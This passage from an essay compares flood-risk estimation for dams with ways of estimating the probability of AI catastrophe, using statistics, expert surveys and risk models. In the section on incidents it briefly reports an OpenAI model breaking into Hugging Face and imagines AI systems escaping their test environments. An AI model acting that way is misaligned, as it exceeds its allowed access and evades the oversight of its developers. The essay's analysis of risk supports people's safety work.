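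Delaying AI also harms people who didn't consent to the delay. Someone with a fatal illness might gladly accept the risk of a catastrophe for the chance of a cure, and a majority vote against it would deny them that chance. But safety law generally restrains those who create a danger for others, and seldom lets them proceed because they might also cure a disease. A worldwide vote is hard to imagine, so the practical question is which institution should act for the people at risk.

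The Dutch parliament has a strong claim to set flood standards because its voters live behind the dikes or near people who do, pay for the flood defenses, and can vote for a stricter law. The Bureau of Reclamation has a weaker claim because it owns the dams it evaluates under its own guidelines, but it is a public agency that answers to Congress. An AI company answers mainly to its investors, who receive the profits while everyone shares the risk of extinction.

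In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. In those industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk after weighing the benefits, and companies have to prove that they meet it. American nuclear operators, for example, must keep the yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 and the yearly chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. AI companies, by contrast, still mostly govern themselves.

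Self-regulation doesn't even produce clear limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework 4 percent for setting a risk tolerance, which means stating the most risk the developer would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company releasing a model necessarily accepts some risk, whether or not it writes down how much.

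At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on Earth (Fortune, 2026). Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. But in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which put 98 statements to 166 experts in 2024, participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set the thresholds alone.

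No parliament represents everyone whom an AI catastrophe could kill. If the United States set a limit for its own developers, it would also be deciding for the other 96 percent of the world's people. That would still be better than leaving the choice to the developers, because American voters would share the danger and could remove officials who misjudged it. A treaty would have a better claim to set the limit, but the countries with the leading developers would have to agree to it.

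The collider dispute suggests that when a risk limit is set matters, as well as who sets it. In 1999 physicists calculated bounds on the chance that a new American collider would destroy the Earth. Under one set of assumptions the bound was about 1 in 10,000, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew that claim after Kent objected, but Kent understands that the government had approved the experiments partly because of the original paper. Kent recommends agreeing on the acceptable risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and involving experts who have no stake in the result. For AI, that would mean setting the limit before a company has a finished model and a release date.

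## How floods rarer than the record are estimated

A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is of little use unless engineers can estimate the size of a flood that rare, and they have to do so from short records. Most river gauges have run for less than a century (Reinders and Muñoz, *Improvements to Flood Frequency Analysis on Alluvial Rivers Using Paleoflood Data*), and a century has only about a 1 percent chance of containing a 10,000-year flood. The gauge at Arughat in Nepal, for example, has informed the design of a proposed dam 263 metres high, but its public record covers only 1969 to 2015 (Sharma, Ghimire and colleagues, 2020, *Bayesian Characterization of Uncertainties Surrounding Fluvial Flood Hazard Estimates*).

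Engineers fit a curve to the floods they have measured and extend it to rarer ones. To correct the extended curve, they then look for evidence outside the gauge record, such as sand that ancient floods left in rock alcoves.

### Fitting a curve to yearly maxima

The calculation starts with the highest flow in each year. Asquith, Kiang and Cohn (2017), in *Application of At-Site Peak-Streamflow Frequency Analyses for Very Low Annual Exceedance Probabilities*, use 103 of these peaks from the Raritan River at Manville, New Jersey, ranging from 6,660 cubic feet per second in 2000 to 77,600 in 1999. A peak's rank gives a rough estimate of its rarity. The largest of n peaks gets a yearly probability of 1/(n + 1), or 1 in 104 here, the next largest gets 2 in 104, and so on. Analysts need a formula to estimate floods rarer than 1 in 104, because the ranks stop there.

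A common choice is the generalized extreme value distribution. It puts the chance that a year's highest flow exceeds x at

1 − exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

The location μ sets the general level of the yearly maxima, and the scale σ sets how widely they spread. The shape ξ controls how quickly larger floods become rarer, and there are three cases:

- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes 1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)), the Gumbel distribution. Each tenfold increase in the return period adds about the same amount, 2.3σ, to the flood.
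- If ξ is positive, the distribution has a heavy tail (the Fréchet type), and each tenfold increase adds more than the last.
- If ξ is negative, floods have a ceiling at μ − σ/ξ (the Weibull type).

Solving the formula for x gives the T-year flood:

x = μ + (σ/ξ) × ([−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1)

Suppose three rivers have a location of 100 and a scale of 30, in any unit of flow. For a shape of 0.2 and a return period of 10,000 years, the term in square brackets is about 0.0001, and raising it to the power −0.2 gives 6.31. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 30/0.2 gives 796, and adding the location of 100 gives a flood of 896.

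| Shape | 2-year flood | 100-year flood | 1,000-year flood | 10,000-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (ceiling at 250) | 111 | 190 | 212 | 226 |
| 0 | 111 | 238 | 307 | 376 |
| 0.2 | 111 | 326 | 547 | 896 |

The flow stays below 111 in half of all years on all three rivers, so ordinary years provide almost no information about the shape. The 100-year floods for shapes of 0 and 0.2 differ by about a third, but the 10,000-year floods differ by more than a factor of two. If engineers assume a shape of 0 and build a dam to withstand a flow of 376, but the true shape is 0.2, the river will exceed that flow about once in 186 years.

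A century of data may not be enough to tell which shape is right. On average, a century contains one flood above 238 if the shape is 0 and almost four if it is 0.2. But even with a shape of 0.2, about one century in ten would contain no more than one such flood.

An engineer who considers the two shapes equally likely should average their probabilities for a given flood, rather than their flood sizes for a given probability. The chance of a flood exceeding 376 is then about 1 in 365 a year. To reduce the annual chance of a flood exceeding the dam's capacity to 1 in 10,000, the dam must withstand 774, which is much closer to the pessimistic estimate than to the optimistic one. Uncertainty about the curve therefore raises the estimated probability of a given flood, and a designer who uses only the best-fitting curve omits this increase.

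### Why theory supports the formula, and when it fails

The formula comes from extreme value theory, whose central result is roughly analogous to the central limit theorem, but for maxima instead of averages. If the largest of many independent values from the same distribution, suitably rescaled, approaches a stable distribution as the number of values grows, that distribution must belong to the generalized extreme value family. This holds for almost any starting distribution. A yearly peak is the largest of 365 daily flows, so the formula is a natural candidate.

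Rivers meet these conditions only approximately. High water lasts for days, so a year of daily flows contains far fewer than 365 independent values, and a desert river may have only two or three floods a year. Cheng and colleagues list this clustering of high flows, along with short records and slow convergence to the theoretical form, as the main difficulties with environmental data.

The values must also come from the same distribution, but floods caused by different kinds of weather may not. The Raritan's five largest peaks all came from tropical cyclones and fell between August 19 and September 22. If other storms cause most of the smaller peaks, a curve fitted to all 103 years depends largely on weather that doesn't produce the largest floods.

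The Bureau of Reclamation's *Hydrologic Hazard Analysis* (2019) recommends fitting a separate curve to each type of storm and then combining them. Suppose ordinary storms have a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding a certain flow each year, and hurricanes have a 1 in 200 chance. The combined chance is 1 − 0.999 × 0.995, or about 1 in 167. Using separate curves is more realistic than using a single curve, but it leaves even less data for estimating the hurricane curve.

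### The American method

US federal agencies use a different formula, the log-Pearson type III distribution. Their guidelines, Bulletin 17C, have replaced the 1982 edition, Bulletin 17B. Analysts take the base-10 logarithm of each yearly peak and calculate the mean m, the standard deviation s and the skew, which measures how lopsided the values are. The T-year flood Q then follows from

log Q = m + K × s

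where K depends on the return period and the skew. For a 10,000-year flood, K is 3.72 if the skew is zero and 5.38 if it is 0.748, the Raritan's value. With the Raritan's mean of 4.2204 and standard deviation of 0.1734, zero skew would give a 10,000-year flood of about 73,000 cubic feet per second, which is less than the 1999 flood. The measured skew gives about 142,000. For the 100-year flood the two results are much closer, at about 42,000 and 52,000. Skew has much the same role here as the shape parameter, and a short record is just as poor a guide to it.

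USGS considers the standard guidance adequate for return periods of about 10 to 500 years. The method assumes that the odds of a flood don't change over time. USGS's *Peak Streamflow Trends in North Dakota* (2024) notes that Bulletin 17C gives no guidance on how to allow for trends.

Asquith and colleagues tested how much the choice of formula matters by fitting the generalized extreme value distribution to the logarithms of the same 103 peaks. The 10,000-year flood came out at 96,800 cubic feet per second, about a third lower than the log-Pearson result. The 90 percent confidence interval ran from 44,910 to 361,800, and its lower end was well below a flood that had already happened. The fitted parameters also imply an upper limit of about 245,000 for floods on the river, but the interval extends past it, so the data can't establish that such a limit exists.

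One formula was rejected because its upper limit was lower than the Raritan's two largest recorded floods. The five remaining three-parameter formulas fitted the ordinary years similarly well, but their estimates of the flood with a yearly chance of 1 in a million ranged from 153,000 to 7,069,000 cubic feet per second. Standard tests of fit are little help in choosing among these formulas, because they mostly compare the curves where data are plentiful.

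### Evidence from outside the gauge record

Analysts can get more data by pooling records from similar rivers. Twenty gauges with 50 years of records each provide 1,000 station-years. Analysts can divide each river's floods by that river's average flood, so that large and small rivers share one curve. If the same storms flood many of the rivers, the pooled records provide less information than 1,000 independent years would, because peaks from the same storm are not independent observations.

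People also recorded floods before there were gauges. The Potomac's flood of 1889 reached 460,000 cubic feet per second, six years before regular measurements began at Point of Rocks, Maryland. USGS's *Historical and Paleoflood Analyses for Probabilistic Flood-Hazard Assessments* illustrates two other sources: flood heights marked on a wall in Indiana and a flood scar on a tree in South Dakota. Even a vague newspaper report can help. In an example from USGS's *Flood-Frequency Estimation for Very Low Annual Exceedance Probabilities* (2020), a statement that an 1880 flood was the largest since 1869 means that every flood in between was smaller. Bulletin 17C's fitting method accepts such upper limits and ranges as well as exact flows.

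Evidence of ancient floods, or paleofloods, can extend the record by thousands of years. When floodwater backs up into a sheltered alcove in a canyon wall, it slows and drops sand and silt. The water must have risen at least as high as the deposit. A hydraulic model converts that height into a flow, and radiocarbon dating gives the deposit's approximate age. USGS's *Flood-Frequency Analyses from Paleoflood Investigations for Spring, Rapid, Boxelder, and Elk Creeks* (2011) used deposits like these in the Black Hills of South Dakota. The largest flood it identified happened about 440 years ago and left sediment in an alcove above Rapid Creek.

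Ground that floods have left undisturbed is also evidence of how rare large floods are. Suppose a terrace beside a river shows no sign of flooding for 1,000 years. If the yearly chance of a flood reaching it were 1 in 100, the chance of 1,000 dry years would be 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, it would be 37 percent. The dry terrace therefore practically rules out a yearly chance of 1 in 100.

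Engineers can also simulate floods from rainfall. Regional records show how often heavy rain falls, and a model draws storms at random along with soil wetness, snow depth and other conditions. These conditions matter because a 200-year storm on melting snow can cause a larger flood than a 1,000-year storm on dry ground. For Unity Dam in Oregon, the Bureau of Reclamation ran 20,000 simulations with each of eleven plausible sets of settings. At each probability, analysts ranked the eleven results, took the sixth as the best estimate, and used the second and tenth as the ends of a 90 percent range.

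The weakness of these models is their calibration, because the floods available for checking them are usually only 10- to 25-year events (Neff and Wright, 2022, *Technical Basis for Extending Flood Frequency Curves Beyond Current Consensus Limits*). In a much larger flood, water spreads across the floodplain and may move differently. Running another 200,000 simulations would smooth the results but wouldn't correct a mistake in the model, and the same is true of the insurers' 100,000 simulated years.

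### Two estimates that changed

Evidence of ancient floods can change an estimate substantially, as it did at Red Willow Dam in Nebraska. In 2000 the Bureau of Reclamation relied on regional estimates and put the 10,000-year flood there at 168,000 cubic feet per second. For a new study in 2010, investigators collected evidence of ancient floods just downstream of the dam and in neighbouring watersheds. Neff and Wright report that the new figure was 64,300, with a 90 percent interval from 29,300 to 177,000. By the new estimates, a flow of 168,000 is close to the 200,000-year flood.

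The analysts then tested how much the result depended on individual pieces of evidence. Leaving out the evidence that none of the more recent ancient floods had exceeded a certain level raised the estimate to 94,200. Adding one more ancient flood raised it to 90,500. Both estimates are inside the interval, but a single piece of evidence can change the estimate by more than 40 percent, which is a good reason for a second investigator to check the field work.

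USGS's *Streamflow estimates (fit) for selected annual exceedance probabilities and associated confidence intervals* compares two analyses of Rapid Creek. One uses 81 gauged years, and the other adds four historical floods and evidence of ancient floods, for a total span of 1,290 years. The added evidence raised the 10,000-year flood estimate from 119,600 to 203,300 cubic feet per second and the 100-year estimate from 7,156 to 13,320.

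| River and evidence | 10,000-year flood, cubic feet per second | Confidence interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raritan, 103 gauged years | 96,800 | 44,910 to 361,800 | 8 |
| Rapid Creek, 81 gauged years | 119,600 | 27,080 to 7,572,000 | 280 |
| Rapid Creek, with historical and ancient floods | 203,300 | 79,250 to 776,700 | 10 |
| Red Willow, with ancient floods | 64,300 | 29,300 to 177,000 | 6 |

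Based on the gauge alone, the upper limit for Rapid Creek is roughly the average flow of the Amazon, which is implausible for a creek. The ancient evidence ruled out a flow that large but still left a tenfold range. USGS found that this evidence also shrank the 95 percent intervals for less extreme floods, the 100- to 500-year ones, by at least 78 percent across the six stretches of creek in the Black Hills study.

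Extra evidence can widen the range of an estimate. On the Escalante River in Utah, the ancient floods were much larger than any in the gauge record, and including them could increase the uncertainty. The narrower range without them probably came from measuring the river during a quiet period, which made the estimate look more certain than it was.

All the intervals in the table assume that the analysts chose the right formula, so the full uncertainty is wider. Even if they did, a sixfold range in flow corresponds to a very large range in probability. At the upper end of the Red Willow interval, the river exceeds a flow of 64,300 about once in 1,400 years, and at the lower end, less than once in 200,000 years. If the dam failed whenever the river exceeded that flow, its annual chance of failure could be about seven times the Bureau of Reclamation's 1-in-10,000 guideline or less than a twentieth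 of it.

### How far the curve can go

The Bureau of Reclamation has published limits on how far analysts can credibly extend a flood-frequency curve in the western United States. It gives a typical limit for the data that most sites have and a best-case limit for unusually good data.

| Data | Typical limit | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge at the site | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| Gauges across the region | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
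| Rainfall across the region | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Gauge and ancient floods at the site | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Gauges and ancient floods across the region | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Several regional data sets combined | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The 1 in 200 limit comes from a rule of thumb that a curve shouldn't extend past twice the length of the record, which seldom exceeds 100 years in the West. (Neff and Wright's copy of the table has 1 in 500 in that cell, but their text supports 1 in 200.) The limit for ancient floods at a single site reflects climate, because deposits older than about 10,000 to 12,000 years come from floods caused by very different weather and are a poor guide to present risk. The limits are expert judgements, and Neff and Wright advise setting them separately for each site.

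Dam owners often need estimates well beyond these limits. The Bureau of Reclamation extends its curves to a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million, a thousand times rarer than the best case in the table. It caps the curves at the probable maximum flood so that the estimated flow does not rise indefinitely.

### Knowledge or convention

An estimate that goes beyond the data may be more an agreed way of producing a number than a measurement. The Bureau of Reclamation concedes that nobody can verify a curve extended far past its data. Asquith and colleagues quote an earlier review that found "no solid theoretical basis" for choosing one type of distribution for floods. In South Africa, van der Spuy found that the three most widely used distributions, including log-Pearson type III and the generalized extreme value, tend to perform poorly for rarer floods.

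The Australian guidelines openly rely on convention for the most extreme floods, prescribing a procedure whose error nobody can quantify. The procedure assigns the "maximum" rainfall a yearly probability that depends only on the size of the drainage basin. The Bureau of Reclamation uses other parts of the Australian method but doesn't endorse that rule, so two competent engineers following different agencies' rules can get different probabilities for the same storm. Builders need a number to choose the height of a dam, but that need doesn't make the estimate accurate.

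Estimates of rare floods are not purely arbitrary, because they have to change when someone finds new physical evidence, such as old flood mud in an alcove. The Red Willow estimate, for example, fell by more than 60 percent. Ancient evidence also means that some 10,000-year estimates require much less extrapolation than they seem to. With 5,000 years of good evidence, a 10,000-year estimate extends the record only twofold, which is as far as the rule of thumb allows for a gauge record.

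Estimates for many rivers can also be tested together, as insurers' failure rates can. A thousand rivers with 100 years of new measurements each would provide 100,000 river-years, in which about ten floods should exceed the 10,000-year level. If 50 did, the estimated levels would probably be too low, though the count would be less reliable because a single storm can flood several rivers. Nobody can yet run such a test for AI catastrophes, which have no comparable record.

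Both sides are right, but about different estimates. The estimate of the 10,000-year flood at Red Willow can reasonably be called knowledge, although it has a sixfold range and is at the edge of what the Bureau of Reclamation considers credible. An estimate for the same return period on the Raritan, made from the gauge alone, is mostly convention, because 10,000 years is 50 times the best-case limit for gauge data. Any estimate of a 1-in-a-million flood is convention, whatever the river.

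An owner can still use conventional numbers to decide which dams to repair first, for the same reason that Kind's ranking of Dutch areas was more certain than the individual standards. The numbers are much less useful for comparing a dam with a fixed limit such as 1 in 10,000.

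## How the probability of an AI catastrophe is estimated

No AI catastrophe has happened, so analysts cannot fit a curve to past data, as a flood engineer with a century of measurements can. They have instead based their estimates on the years without a catastrophe, counts of smaller incidents, models of how a disaster would unfold, and expert opinion. The resulting yearly probabilities differ by factors of hundreds, partly because they describe different events.

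### What four quiet years show

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in the four years since then no AI system has caused a catastrophe. If the yearly chance were p, the chance of four quiet years would be (1 − p)^4. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that would make so quiet a record only 5 percent likely:

(1 − p)^4 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

Four years without an AI catastrophe rule out only yearly chances above about 53 percent. Ten such years would lower the bound to 26 percent, and a hundred would lower it to 3 percent. Showing that the yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, all with the same level of risk. Even the past four years don't meet that condition, because the models of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2022.

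The 53 percent is the highest yearly probability that the record does not rule out, not an estimate of the risk. Someone who began by treating every yearly probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely would now put next year's chance at 1 in 6, while someone who began with good reasons to believe it was 1 in a million would still believe that. Four years of data are too few to settle their disagreement.

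Counting model-years instead of calendar years doesn't lower the upper bound on the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe. If 100 models had each run for four years without a catastrophe, the record would contain 400 model-years, and the upper bound for each model would be about 0.75 percent a year. But the chance that at least one of the 100 causes a catastrophe in a given year would still be up to 1 − 0.9925^100, or 53 percent. Dam-years were useful to the Bureau of Reclamation because it wanted to know how often a single dam fails, whereas the worry with AI is a catastrophe from any model.

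A record with no catastrophes is even weaker evidence that the risk of extinction is low. Nobody would survive an extinction to consult the record, so any record people can consult will contain none, however high the risk was.

### Incidents and near misses

Smaller failures, such as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, happen often enough that analysts can count them. They can then estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe by multiplying the number of these near misses per year by the chance that one of them becomes a catastrophe. If ten AI systems a year escaped from their test environments, and 1 in 10,000 escapes led to a catastrophe, the yearly chance would be about 1 in 1,000.

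Counting escapes can establish that ten happen a year, but not that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If 40 escapes in four years all ended harmlessly, the upper bound on the chance of catastrophe is 7.2 percent per escape. At ten escapes a year, the yearly bound is again 53 percent. Near misses lower the bound only if investigators can work out which other safeguards would have had to fail, and how likely those failures were. Near misses are more useful for exposing particular weaknesses, such as OpenAI's missing monitoring in the Hugging Face case.

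Analysts could also fit an exceedance curve to small losses and extend it to large ones. This is at least possible for cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that evaluators can draw on decades of breach reports and vulnerability databases for cyberattacks, but have no comparable database of biological attacks. Even for cyberattacks, the largest events may have different causes from the ordinary ones, as the Raritan's largest floods did, so records of thousands of small frauds are little help in estimating how often someone will shut down a power grid.

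### From a scenario to a number

When the record is too thin, analysts can break a disaster into steps and estimate each one. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, sets out such a method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. They proceed as follows:

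1. They choose a scenario, which consists of an attacker, a target and a method. One scenario is a mid-level criminal group using ransomware, which locks up a victim's data for money, against small companies.
2. They break it into a causal chain with four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They then split the chance of success into steps, such as breaking in and moving through the network, using a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics.
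3. They estimate each quantity for a world without useful AI, from incident reports, police data and expert review.
4. They choose a measure of AI ability. Here it is performance on Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of 40 hacking tasks.
5. They ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth is in between.
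6. A computer draws random values from one expert's ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this many times across all the experts. The output is a range of estimates for the expected yearly damage.

Some invented numbers show how the chain works. If 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $200,000, the expected damage is

100 × 50 × 0.02 × $200,000 = $20 million a year

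Suppose AI raises these to 150 groups, 60 attempts, 3 percent and $250,000. The damage more than triples, to $67.5 million, although no single quantity has risen by more than 50 percent. Errors also multiply, so if the experts underestimate all four quantities by a factor of two, the total is too low by a factor of 16.

### What SaferAI found

Murray's team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated only the small-company ransomware scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. That scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different specialists, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

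In seven of the nine scenarios, giving attackers the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. It increased further with a hypothetical AI that could solve all the test tasks. No single quantity explained the increases across the scenarios.

Both the experts and the language model made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6 percent on average, but the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The experts' estimates implied a much larger rise in total damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. The eight scenarios without human estimates may therefore understate the risk.

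AI appeared to reduce the damage in two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. One reason was that the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is at least possible. The other was an artifact of the estimates, because the model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original data, which cut off the worst outcomes and lowered the average.

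The human experts also made some odd estimates. One estimated that a quantity would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they had overlooked the figure without AI. Another gave the same estimate regardless of how capable the AI was. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but hope that publishing them will help experts find where they disagree.

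Even with better estimates, this method's results couldn't be compared directly with an insurer's 1-in-200 loss or an F-N line. The simulation produces a range for average yearly damage, which reflects the experts' uncertainty. It doesn't give the chance that damage in a single year will exceed $100 billion. Estimating that chance would require modelling the rare, very costly attacks separately, which the team recommends for future work.

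### An estimate for biological attacks

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates deaths instead of dollars. The study covers only the risk that a group of up to five people, acting without a state or terrorist organisation, starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Its model has six quantities: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

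Righetti draws on past attacks, comparable events, a forecasting survey and interviews with biologists. The main scenario assumes that AI enables a further 10 percent of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, that AI also helps with planning, and that no new safeguards are introduced. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) then reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. The ranges in the table are 90 percent intervals.

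| | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the work | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

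The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because Righetti thinks the newly capable people are less likely to try than trained virus researchers. The reviewers gave similar figures, but this is weak confirmation because they could see Righetti's analysis and may have stayed close to it.

A larger survey had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was. The median expert put the chance in 2028 at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The 0.3 percent estimate therefore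 relied partly on a mistaken forecast of AI progress, and the 1.5 percent estimate is now more relevant.

The same experts thought safeguards would remove most of the added risk. They put the yearly chance at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and at 0.4 percent if the models were also protected against misuse and screening of DNA orders was mandatory.

Righetti's central figures are medians, so they understate the average. If the uncertainty around the 1.0 percent estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average probability is about 2.5 percent. The average is the figure to compare with a limit, just as an engineer unsure which of two flood curves is right should average their probabilities.

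The usefulness of ranges this wide depends on the limit they are compared with. Applied worldwide, the Dutch individual limit allows 80,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti's figure of 14,000 is well below that, but the top of the range is almost four times the limit, so a regulator would need better evidence to tell whether the risk exceeds it. Under the dam agencies' limit of 0.001 expected deaths a year, even the bottom of the range is more than a million times too high, and further study is unlikely to change that. But the risk without AI help also exceeds the dam limit, by a factor of 2 million, so that limit can't separate a dangerous AI model from a harmless one.

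### How dam teams do it differently

Dam engineers also judge the probability of each step towards a failure and multiply the results, but they have more evidence for their judgements. They can start from a historical failure rate, inspect the dam, and drill another hole if two engineers disagree about the soil. Nobody has data linking a score on a hacking test to the success of real attacks, as Murray's team acknowledges, so its experts have to estimate the link by intuition.

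Dam and cyberattack risk estimates also differ in where the uncertainty lies. A dam panel gets its flood and earthquake probabilities from specialists and mostly judges how the structure would respond. For cyberattacks, the number of attackers and attempts corresponds to the flood. Murray's experts disagreed far more about such quantities than about the chance that each step of an attack succeeds.

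Dam teams can also come closer to listing every way their structure could fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, explains that traditional risk assessment assumes people can identify most failures in advance. That is a poor assumption for a general-purpose system that millions of people use in ways its developer never planned. It doesn't fully hold for dams either, since the Bureau of Reclamation's early assessments left out some known causes of failure.

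Dam owners can cope with such omissions partly because they don't rely on the estimate alone. Whatever the calculated risk, they install filters and spillways that engineers understand well. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found the same combination of firm requirements and probability estimates in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. This combination is harder to achieve for AI because developers train a model instead of designing its parts one by one, so they can't point to a component and show that it will prevent a given failure.

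### Recent estimates

Most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from asking people for the probability directly, without breaking it into steps. The best-known survey dates from 2023, when 1,321 AI researchers gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for that survey. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The same study put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, probably in large part because worried people are more likely to attend.

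For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts between May 19 and June 10, 2026, how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate answers for slow AI progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

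Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. They defined it as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something such as democracy. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and each expert rated the risks in their own field.

| Who and when | Event | Period | Estimate |
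|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None stated | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, slow progress, mid-2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | Median 0.08% |
| | | By 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress, mid-2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | Median 1% |
| | | By 2100 | Median 10% |
| Specialists, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2025 to 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

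A probability of 21.5 percent over five years, spread evenly, is about 4.7 percent a year. The rapid-progress estimate of 1 percent by 2030 is about 0.2 percent a year. Much of the gap comes from how each estimate defines a catastrophe. An event can count as an AI catastrophe in the Saeri study and still cost less than insurers expect to pay for natural catastrophes in an average year. The 1 percent estimate is for an event that kills a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people.

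The highest estimate in the Saeri study is 21.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent. The interval measures uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, and the real risk could easily be outside it. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the estimate fell to 12 percent. Adding up the 24 risks would not give a valid total, because one event could count under several of them.

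Even the lowest estimate in the table is high by flood-protection standards. Under the Dutch limit on individual risk, a catastrophe that killed a random tenth of humanity could have a yearly chance of at most 1 in 10,000. The slow-progress estimate for 2030 is roughly 1 in 5,600 a year, and the rapid-progress estimate is about 1 in 450.

Some well-known figures can't go in such a table. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent. Irving gave no period, so his figure can't be converted to a yearly probability. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Comparing his figure with an unconditional forecast would also require an estimate of how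 likely regulation or a slowdown is.

Language models' estimates vary much less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the 2023 survey question. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. This agreement is poor evidence that 10 percent is right, because developers train these models on much of the same text, and 241 answers may contain little more information than a handful would.

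### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a developer produces a careful argument that the yearly chance of catastrophe from its model is 1 in a million. There is some chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, such as a missing type of attack or a faulty test. If that chance is 1 percent, and the risk would be 1 percent a year if the argument were wrong, the total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

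or about 1 in 10,000. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Improving the calculation until it gives 1 in a billion would leave the total almost unchanged, while halving the chance of a mistake would nearly halve it.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the safety studies for the Large Hadron Collider as their main example. It matters most for very small probabilities. If the developer's estimate were 1 percent, and there were a 1 percent chance that it was mistaken and the true figure was 10 percent, the total would rise only to 1.09 percent. Mistakes can also make an estimate too high, but correcting an estimate of 1 in a million can't lower it by more than 1 in a million.

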